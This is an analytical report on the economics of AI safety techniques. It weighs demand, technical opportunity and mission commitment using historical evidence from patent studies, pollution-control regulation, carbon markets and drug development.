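# What drives the development and adoption of AI safety techniques

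## What could drive a safety technique, and how can one tell?

An AI safety technique is a method, tool or procedure meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. These techniques vary widely. In feedback training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that score well. A misuse filter scans requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Interpretability tools let researchers work out which patterns inside a model produce which behaviour. A danger test checks, usually before release, whether a model can do something its developer would need to guard against, such as breaking into a computer network.

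Companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produce many safety techniques. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes produce others. All of them require money, computing power or time, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer, so a company's reasons for developing or using them are not obvious. Customers, regulators and courts may demand them, better models may make them possible or reduce the resources they need, or the people in charge may care about the harm.

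An explanation of what drives a safety technique has to cover both its development and its adoption, which can be years apart. Development means inventing a technique and improving it until it works. Adoption means using it regularly in models or products, and the adopter need not be the inventor. Research staff or academic groups with grants choose what to try to invent, while the managers responsible for a product's cost and release date choose what goes into it. Suppose a university laboratory develops an interpretability tool out of curiosity, and no company uses it until a hospital chain refuses to buy a model without one. Curiosity explains why the tool exists, but an investigator who stopped there would miss the customer demand that led to its adoption.

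### Three candidate drivers

From here on, "demand" means pressure from customers, regulators, courts and insurers, who can reward or punish a developer. Economists call the effect of demand on innovation "demand-pull". A related idea is induced innovation, which is invention prompted by prices, market size or rules that make it more valuable. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

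Technical opportunity, which economists call "technology-push", means advances in knowledge or model capability that make a technique possible or cheaper. For example, a developer might have wanted a reliable misuse filter for years but been unable to build one until models could distinguish a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's.

Mission commitment is the willingness of founders, staff or funders to put more into safety than they would get back through sales, legal compliance or reputation. Economists seldom need this concept to explain ordinary industries, but it is relevant here because the founders of several leading AI companies gave safety as a reason for starting them.

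If one driver were doing most of the work, the record ought to look something like this:

| Driver | Who invents | When | What advances | What lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Firms under the most pressure from buyers or regulators, and suppliers who sell to those firms | Around the time of a rule, a lawsuit or a large contract | Techniques whose effect a buyer or inspector can see | Protection for outsiders, and against harms nobody has yet suffered |
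| Technical opportunity | Whoever has the strongest models and the most relevant knowledge, whatever their motives | Soon after a capability advance, at many firms at once | Techniques that share tools with ordinary capability research | Techniques for which the science is missing, however much people want them |
| Mission commitment | Organisations with committed founders, staff or funders, including some with nothing to sell | Before any customer or rule asks, and for as long as the people and money stay | Work on severe or distant harms, often in published form that rivals can use | Routine safeguards that the market would supply anyway |

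The last column is the most useful because the three accounts differ in what they predict will go undone. All three predict progress on a filter that customers like, that current models make easy to build and that conscientious staff are glad to work on, so progress on such a filter is almost no evidence for one account over another.

### Why one might expect too little

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so those who cause it don't factor it into their decisions. If a company's chatbot misquotes a price to its customers, the company hears about it and pays for the mistake. If someone uses an image generator to make intimate pictures of a neighbour without consent, the harm falls on the neighbour, who was never a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives a similar example and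 adds that incentives to prevent harm weaken further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If this argument is right, companies will protect paying users fairly well and everyone else poorly.

Knowledge spillovers also lead to a shortage. A spillover is a benefit that others, including rivals, get from an invention without paying for it. Say a new method costs 20 to discover and would save each of five developers 8. Together they would save 40, but a developer that did the research alone would spend 20 to save 8, so each waits for another to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for advanced AI, argues that safety research fits this pattern well. Economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets, and safety research is mostly intangible. Basic research also has to be funded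 before anyone knows whether it will work. The study's conclusion is mainly about exploratory research, and it is based on how research behaves in general, not on a measured shortfall in AI safety. Spillovers help adoption, however, because the same ease of copying that discourages a firm from inventing a method lets its rivals adopt it cheaply once someone has published it.

Whether a firm invests "too little" in safety also depends on its position in the supply chain and on the benchmark used. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model with one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on top of it. The provider may underinvest in safety because it does not collect the full surplus its investment creates further down the chain. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would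 maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. That benchmark is based on profit and does not directly measure harm to third parties.

Despite these benefits, safety techniques also have a downside called the alignment tax, which is the money, computing power or time they require, or the usefulness lost. Researchers tend to measure one part of this tax at a time. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures how far a model's score on a general set of tests falls after safety training, so a drop from 70 to 67 is a tax of three points. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the usefulness lost on harmless requests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which concerns the race to build more general AI, treats the tax as extra computing and time that slow development.

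The losses can be substantial. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which feedback training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also describes work by Huang and colleagues in which a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. Lin's team tried several remedies and got the best results from model merging, which combines the internal settings of several versions of a model. According to the survey, such remedies reduce the losses but don't eliminate them.

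The before-and-after measure can mislead because the tax falls whenever a developer does less safety training, even if the techniques haven't improved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this by first fixing a safety target, such as a maximum rate of rule-breaking answers on a set test, and then measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it. The paper separately counts the training data and computing needed to reach the target. A fixed target is necessary for telling whether technical progress has reduced these amounts, because otherwise a drop could simply reflect a lower level of safety.

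### An adoption inequality

A small piece of bookkeeping, this report's own and not drawn from any of the studies, helps to keep the drivers apart. A developer adopts a safety technique when

**s + e + m ≥ c**

where *s* is the sales it gains or keeps by adopting, *e* is the penalties and damages it avoids, *m* is the value it places on preventing harm beyond those, and *c* is the alignment tax. All four are in the same unit, say millions of dollars a year. Demand works through *s* and *e*, mission commitment through *m*, and technical opportunity mostly by lowering *c*.

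If s = 4, e = 2, m = 3 and c = 10, the left side is 9 and the developer does not adopt the technique. Even if the technique would spare outsiders 30 in harm, and so leave society far better off, the developer would still be right, by its own calculation, to leave it out. The harm to outsiders is an externality, because the developer counts only the part of the 30 that returns as penalties or weighs on someone's conscience.

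Now a capability advance halves *c* to 5, perhaps because the new model loses less usefulness in safety training. The sum is still 9, so the developer adopts. The fall in *c* drove this change, even though sales are the largest term on the left, because sales stayed at 4. With *c* still at 10, the developer would also have adopted if a regulator had raised expected penalties from 2 to 3, if a new board had cared slightly more, or if there had been one more cautious customer.

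The answer also depends on which cases are compared. When the tax was still 10, a second developer with the same sales, penalties and costs as the first but m = 5 would have had a sum of 11 and adopted early. Mission commitment explains why this firm adopted when its rival did not, and the fall in *c* explains why the rival adopted later. Both explanations are true of the same technique, so arguing over which one is "the driver" would settle nothing. The useful question is which term changed or differed between the cases.

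The inequality describes adoption. A firm deciding whether to *develop* a technique has to guess all four terms years ahead, pay for research that may fail, and expect rivals to copy a success. The terms can also affect one another. If a penalty forces one firm to install a clumsy safeguard this year, that firm may fund engineering that makes the safeguard cheap next year. Firms that face no penalty may then adopt it because *c* has dropped. Demand would have indirectly caused their adoption, but someone looking at just those firms would see only technical progress.

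Outsiders can roughly estimate sales, fines and computing bills, but nobody can observe *m*, the value a board places on a stranger's safety. Attributing whatever the other terms fail to explain to "mission" would make mission commitment impossible to refute. Economists made a very similar mistake with demand.

### How economists argued about the same question

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist, made the case that demand drives invention in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) explains his tests and repeats them on better data. Schmookler started from the premise that the ability to invent is widespread and follows profit. In his account, a larger market draws more invention, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people work in it and come across its problems. He accepted that knowledge matters,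 and that chemical and electronics firms invent more than others because they have rich science behind them. But he argued that their knowledge is adaptable and that demand determines what they use it for.

To test this, Schmookler counted patents on capital goods (machinery and equipment) by the industry that would use them and compared the counts with each industry's investment. For up to 23 industries and various periods between 1936 and 1950, investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents. An industry that invested 10 per cent more received about 10 per cent more inventions. When he instead sorted patents by the industry that produced them and compared the counts with that industry's sales, sales accounted for only about 43 per cent of the variation. Schmookler attributed the difference to technical opportunity. Roughly, an industry's demand led to inventions for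 its use, and these came from whichever industries had the knowledge to make them.

Scherer used a much broader sample of some 15,000 patents that 443 large American corporations received between June 1976 and March 1977. He had four students with technical training read each patent, and assigned the inventions to 245 manufacturing industries. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in capital-goods inventions, but purchases of materials accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in inventions of new industrial materials. The elasticities ran from 0.44 to 0.69, so twice the demand went with well under twice the inventions. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but got far fewer inventions than expected from the general pattern.

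The result for technical opportunity was more striking. Before running any analysis, Scherer sorted the industries that produce inventions into seven classes by how rich their knowledge base seemed. The classes included organic chemicals, electronics, and traditional trades such as sugar refining. Sales alone explained 24 per cent of the variation in these industries' patents, and adding the classes raised the share to 81 per cent. In logarithms, which reduce the influence of the largest industries, the share rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Every extra billion dollars of sales was associated with about 12 more patents in the mechanical industries and about 95 more in electronics. Scherer concluded that the main point of Schmookler's theory held for capital goods, and that any adequate account must include both demand and opportunity.

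Meanwhile, two US government agencies had traced finished inventions back to the ideas they rested on, instead of correlating totals, and had reached opposite answers.

The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined twenty weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, to identify what was new in each compared with its predecessor. Its teams divided these innovations into "events", each consisting of a fresh idea and the work that tested it, and documented 710 of them. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), found that 61 per cent of the events were aimed at a specific system requirement, and that over 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group with a practical problem had defined that problem. Sherwin and Isenson, two of the officials behind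 the project, had caused a stir in 1967 by reporting in *Science* that only 0.3 per cent of events came from undirected science, research that nobody had aimed at a use.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES. It followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory method). Each history began with "nonmission" research, the Foundation's term for work in search of understanding without special regard for its application. The history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s,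 according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) that compares the two projects. About 70 per cent of all the events in TRACES were nonmission research.

Different time windows, the usual explanation, account for only part of the gap between Hindsight's 0.3 per cent and TRACES's 70 per cent. Hindsight looked back about twenty years, while TRACES went as far back as the 1850s, and nonmission research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article reports that 70 per cent of the nonmission events in TRACES had already happened twenty years before the innovation. So out of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were nonmission, and 21 of those fell within the last twenty years. Even if all 30 other events also fell within that period, nonmission research would still make up about 41 per cent of the events in a twenty-year window.

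The rest of the gap must come from other differences, several of which the article lists. Hindsight studied weapons already in service, while TRACES studied novel civilian products up to the moment of their introduction. TRACES let each team classify events without detailed rules, and so may have overcounted nonmission research. Hindsight's definition of an event could miss contributions with no engineering application. The sponsors also had different interests. The Defense Department wanted to know how to get weapons efficiently, and the Foundation needed a reason for Congress to keep funding science. Although this doesn't make either answer false, each sponsor published the one that suited its budget.

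Hindsight's leaders were more careful than their critics sometimes acknowledged. Their final report warns against treating the findings as a verdict on basic science. It adds that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier but knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor.

Hindsight also illustrates what went wrong with "demand". By the final report's count, 61 per cent of events were aimed at a specific system requirement. In Sherwin and Isenson's article, which drew on events from the same project, nearly 95 per cent were motivated by a recognised defence need. The share was higher because need was defined more broadly. If it included anything that someone would find useful, the share would approach 100 per cent.

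Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a number of studies that credited market demand with driving innovation, and judged the findings "seriously flawed and, in many cases, invalid". Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences bearing little resemblance to what economists mean by market demand. The studies also addressed different questions but were presented together as if they had answered the same one. AcaWiki's summary of the article lists further complaints, including that researchers had selected cases by their outcome and had confused the spread of an invention with the act of inventing. Mowery and Rosenberg regarded both demand and supply as crucial, and objected to an exclusive interest in either.

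Fourteen years later, *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) still found the empirical studies inconclusive when taken together. A researcher who works on interpretability because unreliable models frighten her is responding to a "need", and if that counts as demand, then demand explains every AI safety technique. The narrow definition above therefore requires someone who can reward or punish the developer.

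### Four tests

The old dispute suggests that timing could provide better evidence. If danger tests appeared in research papers years before any law required them or any large customer asked for them, then demand in the narrow sense did not cause their development, though it may have driven their adoption later. Timing can mislead, though. Schmookler got his best fit when patent applications followed investment by two years, whereas Scherer found the strongest link with investment in the same year as the invention. Scherer thought this might be chance, or that corporate inventors might anticipate demand. AI developers can also anticipate demand, for example by reading draft bills, so the relevant date is when a pressure became foreseeable, which may be well before it took effect.

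Comparing exposed with unexposed firms solves part of this problem. Suppose a rule binds developers who sell to hospitals but not others. If both groups adopt a safeguard at about the same time, a fall in *c* is a better explanation than the rule. The comparison has to include firms that did not adopt and techniques that failed. Hindsight and TRACES could not include these because both started from successes. A harder problem is that firms choose their exposure. A developer whose staff already worry about harm may seek cautious customers, and its *s* will then partly reflect its *m*.

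Outside shocks help show which way causation runs. A shock here is a change in one term that comes from something other than the developers' own choices, such as an unexpected court ruling, an election, or a sudden shortage of computing power. Correlations like Schmookler's leave open whether investment leads to inventions or good inventions lead an industry to invest, and Scherer's finding of no delay is consistent with both. When a change clearly came from outside, the direction is much less in doubt. This method is weaker for AI because new models arrive every few months, so *c* rarely stays constant long enough to isolate the effect of a ruling.

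The remaining test is to look at the mix of techniques a developer pursues rather than the total amount of safety work. Scherer checked whether industries with fast-rising wages received more capital-goods inventions, as one might expect if expensive labour encourages labour-saving machines, and found no sign that they did. But his count included every kind of capital good, so inventors could have shifted heavily towards labour-saving machines without changing the total. Safety budgets present the same problem. Two developers may spend the same amount, one on keeping its business customers' data private and the other on reducing harms to people who will never buy anything from it, and only a breakdown by technique would show the difference.

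## What made pollution-control technology advance?

Coal-fired power plants are an unusually clear example of demand in the narrow sense. Burning coal releases its sulphur as sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. The harm occurs downwind, so the plant loses nothing by causing it.

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust after the coal has burned. The exhaust passes through a vessel containing an alkaline material, usually wet limestone, which reacts with the gas and holds it. The plant throws the residue away or turns it into gypsum for wallboard. Good modern units remove at least 95 per cent of the gas, but they are expensive to build and add nothing to the electricity the plant can sell. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, note that government creates the whole market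 for equipment of this kind. In the adoption inequality, *s* is roughly zero and *c* is large, so unless the owners care a great deal about other people's health, adoption depends on *e*.

Knowing how to build scrubbers was not enough to make American utilities adopt them. Power stations in London had scrubbers as early as 1926, but more than forty years later, in 1971, only three commercial units were running on American power plants.

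### Patents before and after the rules

Taylor and her co-authors assembled 2,681 patents issued between 1887 and 1997, using categories they got from the American patent examiner who handled this technology, whom they had asked how he searched for earlier inventions. They found at most four patents a year before 1970. The federal government had funded research since 1955, and Congress had passed air-pollution laws in 1955, 1963 and 1967, but those laws left standards to the states and provided little enforcement. In 1970 Congress ordered national standards with strong enforcement, and from then on the number of patents never fell below 76 a year.

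A smaller and cleaner set of 1,237 patents, which Taylor and colleagues selected by keyword, has peaks in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. All but the 1988 peak are close to a new rule: the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, a 1979 standard for new plants, or the 1990 amendments. Congress passed no similar law around 1988, but there was a serious, unsuccessful attempt in the Senate in 1987 to tighten the Act. The experts they interviewed strongly supported the idea that inventors had been preparing for this change. A study that dated demand from the day a law passed would have attributed the 1988 peak to something else.

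To measure the effect of regulation, the researchers built a variable that switches on in years when inventors were probably responding to a government action and off once that response had subsided. It accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the smaller set of patents and 39 per cent in the larger. Public research spending accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in the larger set and a negligible share in the smaller. The comparison somewhat favours regulation, because someone has to judge when each response began and ended, and a variable with adjustable dates will tend to fit better than budget figures. Still, the gap is very wide, and the early record also suggests that regulation mattered more, since fifteen years of public research passed with almost no patents.

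Public research may have helped scrubbers advance even though its effect on patents was weak. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base its standard for new plants on technology that already worked, and utilities argued in court that scrubbers did not qualify. The agency increased its own research to prove them wrong, and its spending peaked in 1975. It had already paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee plant, a test site that Taylor and colleagues regard as key to the scrubbers now used worldwide. Public research may have mattered most by helping the standard survive in court, an effect that patent counts would not measure.

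The strictness of a rule also affected what people invented. Early standards let plants comply in several ways, including cleaning the coal before burning it, which in commercial use removes less than 30 per cent of the sulphur. Patents on coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s. Then the 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent, which cleaning could not achieve. Patents on cleaning fell steeply, and work on a cheaper "dry" type of scrubber picked up. The government kept funding research into coal cleaning after 1979, but private inventors shifted their work to suit the new standard.

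Much of the improvement came only after plants had bought the equipment, so by forcing adoption the rules also brought about some of the later development. Early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and operators sometimes had to shut one down after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. In the 1970s the crew that ran the boiler usually ran the scrubber too, but by the 1980s utilities were hiring chemical engineers or training specialist operators. Records from 88 American plants show that each time the total amount of electricity generated with scrubbing doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising a scrubber fell to 83 per cent of its earlier level. The cost of building a new unit to do the same job also halved over roughly twenty years.

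### Nitrogen oxides in three countries

In *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, Yeh, Rubin and colleagues compare Japan, Germany and the United States, which adopted strict pollution rules at different times. The comparison helps separate the effects of the rules from those of other events, which is impossible using only one country's history in the 1970s.

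Burning fuel also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain. A plant can cheaply achieve a moderate reduction by adjusting its burners. Removing 70 to 90 per cent requires selective catalytic reduction, in which operators inject ammonia into the exhaust and a catalyst helps turn the oxides into nitrogen and water.

The researchers collected 5,071 American patents on controlling these gases, including patents by foreign inventors. The count averaged about 10 a year before 1970, 100 a year from 1971 to 1984, and 165 a year from 1985 to 2000. They measured each country's activity by dividing its share of the exhaust-treatment patents by its share of all American patents, so a figure above 1 means its inventors were concentrating on the problem. Japanese activity surged from 1974 to 1980. Japan introduced its first limits in 1973, and tighter ones took effect in 1978. German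 activity rose from 1982 to 1992, and Germany imposed strict limits in 1983 and tightened them in 1984. American rules could be met with cheap burner changes until the 1990s, and American inventors had no comparable surge.

Yeh and colleagues stop short of claiming that the rules caused the inventions. But a scientific advance would have been available in all three countries at about the same time, so it probably doesn't explain why Japanese inventors acted nearly a decade before German ones.

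American patents still did not surge when strict American rules arrived in the later 1990s, probably because American plants could license finished technology from Japanese and German firms such as Hitachi and Siemens. The technology had also become much cheaper. With each doubling of the world's installed capacity, building costs fell to about 86 per cent of their previous level and running costs to about 58 per cent. The price of catalyst fell from $830 to $220 per cubic foot between 1987 and 2000. Some of these reductions came from competition among suppliers and larger production runs, not just from experience.

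In the United States, regulation was followed by rapid adoption but very little invention, because the technology had already been invented under other governments' rules. Someone who studied only the United States might miss this and conclude that regulation does not produce new technology.

### Permit trading and technology mandates

Pollution rules differ in what they reward. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments led the EPA to require most new coal plants to install a scrubber that removed 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, though plants with low enough emissions had to remove only 70 per cent. The requirement was partly meant to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, whose customers might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal from elsewhere. The 1990 amendments dropped the scrubber requirement. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and they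 could sell any permits they did not use.

Patents on scrubbers peaked before permit trading began and did not rise after the 1990 law, although in economic theory trading should prompt more invention than a mandate. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, asked whether the kind of invention had changed even though the amount had not.

Permit trading might encourage more effective scrubbers than a mandate does. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Under the mandate, it removes 90 per cent and emits 10,000. A scrubber that removed 95 per cent would cut emissions by another 5,000 tons but earn the plant nothing. Under trading, the same cut would free 5,000 permits. At $100 each, near the low price that permits reached in practice, the plant would gain $500,000 a year. A cheaper scrubber would save the plant money under either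 system.

Popp studied 180 scrubbers that entered service between 1973 and 1997. For each one he estimated the stock of relevant knowledge when the plant installed it:

**K(t) = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × P(t−s)**

Here *P(t−s)* is the number of sulphur dioxide patents granted *s* years before year *t*, and the sum runs over all earlier years. The first factor reduces the weight of old patents at a rate β₁, and the second accounts for the gradual spread of new ones at a rate β₂. With his main values of 0.1 and 0.25, a patent counts most about four years after its grant. He then tested how well this stock explained each scrubber's removal rate and running costs, allowing patents from the 1990s to have an additional effect. He also controlled for influences such as the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced in the removal analysis.

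Patents from before 1990 had practically no effect on how much sulfur dioxide scrubbers removed. Four years after its grant, one such patent raised the removal rate by 0.0003 percentage points. A patent from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 points, and the roughly 66 patents granted each year together added about 1.6 points. Running costs fell in both periods. After four years, a typical patent saved a scrubber's owner $4,077 a year if it dated from before 1990 and $6,445 if it dated from the 1990s, against average running costs of $3.05 million. The savings are small for one plant, but every plant can benefit. Popp estimated that one pre-1990 patent was worth about $6 million to the industry over thirty years, roughly four times what American firms spent on research per patent.

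Inventors improved what each rule rewarded. Under the mandate, which rewarded cheaper compliance, they made compliance cheaper. Trading also rewarded cleaner exhaust, and under it they made some progress on both. Plants' purchases fit this pattern. Of the 41 scrubbers in the sample that came under the 90 per cent standard, 18 removed exactly 90 per cent and only seven removed more. Of the 26 that plants installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95 per cent.

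This is in some tension with Taylor and colleagues' finding that the best scrubbers had already reached 95 per cent removal by 1989. The two findings can both be true if vendors could offer 95 per cent but plants under the mandate had no reason to pay for it. Popp checked whether earlier inventions had simply not yet been adopted, by letting each patent take 17 years to reach its full effect, and the earlier patents still had almost no effect on removal. This strengthens his case, but 26 scrubbers are a small sample for a conclusion about the 1990s. Congress had also offered extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90 per cent, so trading was not the only incentive. The improvement may not have lasted, either. *Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) extends the record and reports that newly installed scrubbers became less effective on average after a burst of installations in the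 mid-1990s.

Most plants did not respond to emissions trading by buying a scrubber. In *The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, Grover (2012) examined 16,633 declarations of how plant operators were complying between 1996 and 2005, and interviewed nine people who had worked on the problem. Installing scrubbers made up less than 2 per cent of the declarations, and switching to lower-sulphur fuel about 19 per cent. Replacing the boiler with one of several newer designs, which he judged to require some of the most advanced knowledge, was declared 42 times. About 86 per cent of generating units kept the same compliance method for all ten years.

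These shares count declared choices rather than tons of emissions cut, so they understate the importance of scrubbing. Ellerman and colleagues, whose estimate both Popp and Grover cite, attributed 45 per cent of the reduction in 1995 to scrubbers and 55 per cent to fuel switching. But scrubbers were mostly a mature technology by then, and burning different coal involved little invention.

Low-sulphur coal had become cheap. It lay in thick seams near the surface in and around Wyoming, where companies could mine it with enormous machines, and deregulating American railways had cut the cost of moving it. One utility employee told Grover that in the late 1990s his company paid $65 a ton for deep-mined local coal, while Wyoming coal cost $5 at the mine and another $25 to ship. Wyoming coal holds less energy per ton, so the real saving was a bit over half. Another employee described executives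 who wanted to save up permits and put off buying scrubbers until the technology matured. Mining and rail technology changed a great deal, but almost none of that change was in pollution control.

Under trading, emissions fell at a lower cost than experts had expected, but Taylor and colleagues see no evidence that it spurred invention more than the earlier standards had. They point out that the 1990 law eliminated the expected market for dry scrubbers, which inventors had spent the 1980s improving. Defenders of trading can answer that it arrived too late for a fair test, because two decades of mandates had already brought about most of the development of scrubbers. That seems right but incomplete. A price on pollution leads firms to the cheapest way of cutting it, and they will invent something only when existing methods are inadequate or too expensive.

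### Carbon prices and patents

Carbon dioxide is a better test, because utilities had no equivalent of the scrubber ready to install. In 2005 the European Union launched a carbon market that required more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emitted.

The market covers only large plants, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two similar companies can therefore face different rules because one owns a single plant just above the threshold, which allowed researchers to compare them. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) identified 5,568 companies with regulated plants in 18 countries and followed their applications to the European Patent Office up to 2009.

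Low-carbon patenting rose after the carbon market launched, but it is unclear how much of the rise the market caused. The share of patents that protect low-carbon technology doubled from 2 to 4 per cent within a few years. Regulated firms filed 125 per cent more such patents in 2005–2009 than in the previous five years, while other firms filed 65 per cent more. If regulated firms' patenting would otherwise have grown at the slower rate, the market produced about 585 extra patents, or 2.6 per cent of the low-carbon total. But oil prices were also rising, and regulated firms were far from typical. They made up about one firm in 5,500 but had filed roughly one low-carbon patent in twelve before the market existed.

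The study matched 3,428 regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar turnover and patent histories, and compared how the two groups changed. The regulated firms in this sample filed 36.2 per cent more low-carbon patents than they would have without the market. These extra patents amount to a 9.1 per cent increase across all regulated firms, and to less than 1 per cent of all low-carbon patents at the office. The carbon market explained about 2 per cent of the surge in low-carbon patenting. There was no convincing evidence of a response among 12,000 other firms likely to supply or buy the technology. Permits averaged only about €10 a tonne in this period, so a much larger effect was perhaps unlikely.

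Calel later studied both invention and adoption in about 900 British firms, half of them regulated, up to 2012. The regulated firms increased their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20 to 30 per cent each. Their emissions per unit of output, his proxy for adopting existing methods, did not clearly fall. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with sulphur, he suggests because earlier trading schemes dealt with pollutants for which mandates had already produced mature equipment. He describes the estimates as more suggestive than definitive, since few firms do this kind of research and the effects shrink towards zero in some versions of the analysis.

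Fuel prices seem to work in a similar way. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite an earlier estimate that a rise of nearly 10 per cent in energy prices increased the share of patents devoted to saving energy by about 3 per cent. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles with patents on combustion engines, using firms from 80 countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

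They also found that firms tended to keep inventing the kind of thing they had invented before, a pattern called path dependence. A company with decades of work on combustion engines has the staff and know-how to keep improving them. To redirect its research, a fuel price has to outweigh that advantage as well as the ordinary cost of research, which is one argument for combining a pollution price with research subsidies. Path dependence may also explain why patents on coal cleaning never recovered, even after the 1990 sulphur law made it a useful way to comply again, though cheap low-sulphur coal could explain this equally well.

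### Limits of the analogy with AI

Instruments can measure how much sulphur dioxide enters a scrubber and how much leaves it. This allowed regulators to demand 90 per cent removal, and later to sell and count permits by the ton. Nobody can measure most harm from AI this way. A developer can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers on a fixed test, or how many requests a misuse filter blocks, but it does not know which of the blocked requests would have led to an injury. There may also be no record of the worst harms until they happen.

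AI rules will therefore usually have to reward performance on a proxy for harm, such as a test score. If developers behave as scrubber inventors did, they will reach the required score and then look for cheaper ways to do so. This was acceptable for power plants because regulators measured the pollutant itself, so a plant that achieved 90 per cent removal at lower cost still removed the same share of the pollutant. An AI developer, however, could raise its model's score on a known set of dangerous questions while the model still answered dangerous questions that the test left out.

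The other large difference is who invents the technology. Utilities mostly bought their scrubbers from boiler makers and engineering firms, and the number of American vendors rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. One research manager told Grover that his utility was in the business of supplying electricity and paid little attention to whether its scrubber work was patentable. Large AI developers, by contrast, build many of their own safeguards. The difference matters because of what economists call the ratchet effect, which Popp mentions but does not test. If regulators tighten a standard whenever better technology appears, a regulated firm has a reason not to develop that technology. A separate vendor has a reason to develop it, since a tighter standard means more sales.

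Some AI safety techniques resemble scrubbers more than others do. A misuse filter is added at the end of the process, and an outside company can build one and sell it to several developers. Feedback training changes the model itself, so an outsider would need access that developers rarely give. If demand for AI safety grows, independent suppliers of filters and tests might therefore appear well before independent suppliers of training methods. Developers could still respond to that demand by improving training methods themselves, just as the regulated firms in the European carbon market did the extra inventing themselves.

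## What made new medicines and vaccines appear?

Utilities bought scrubbers because governments required them to. Drug companies mostly sell to patients, insurers and health services that want their products, so sales, the *s* in the adoption inequality, can fund a lot of invention. Medicine also leaves better records than most industries. Regulators list the drugs they approve, and scientists name the grants that funded their papers, so economists can separate the effects of demand and technical opportunity more cleanly than Schmookler or Scherer could. Vaccines are especially relevant to AI safety because vaccinating one person also protects others who paid nothing.

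### Market size

A drug's sales are poor evidence of what prompted its invention, because a good new drug creates sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War moved from youth into middle age between 1970 and 2000, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew and the market for young people's drugs shrank, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

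They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market for each:

**M(c,t) = Σ u(c,a) × i(a,t)**

Here *i(a,t)* is the total income of age group *a* in period *t*, *u(c,a)* is the share of its income that the group spends on drugs in category *c*, and the sum runs over all age groups. Suppose the young spend 0.1 per cent of their income on a category, the middle-aged spend 0.3 per cent, and each group earns $1,000 billion. The potential market is then $4 billion. If the young later earn $800 billion and the middle-aged $1,600 billion, the market grows by 40 per cent to $5.6 billion. Acemoglu and Linn took the spending shares from surveys in the late 1990s and applied them to every period, so a successful new drug could not increase the measured size of its own market.

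They then counted approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs in the United States. When a category's potential market grew by 1 per cent, approvals of non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent. Approvals of drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose by about as much. Adding public research funding to the analysis barely changed the figures. Without antibiotics, however, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7 per cent, and its margin of error includes zero.

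Companies also seemed to plan ahead for demographic change. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients followed the size of the market five years later at least as closely as its size at the time. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from research to approval, so Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responds to the markets companies expect 10 to 20 years later.

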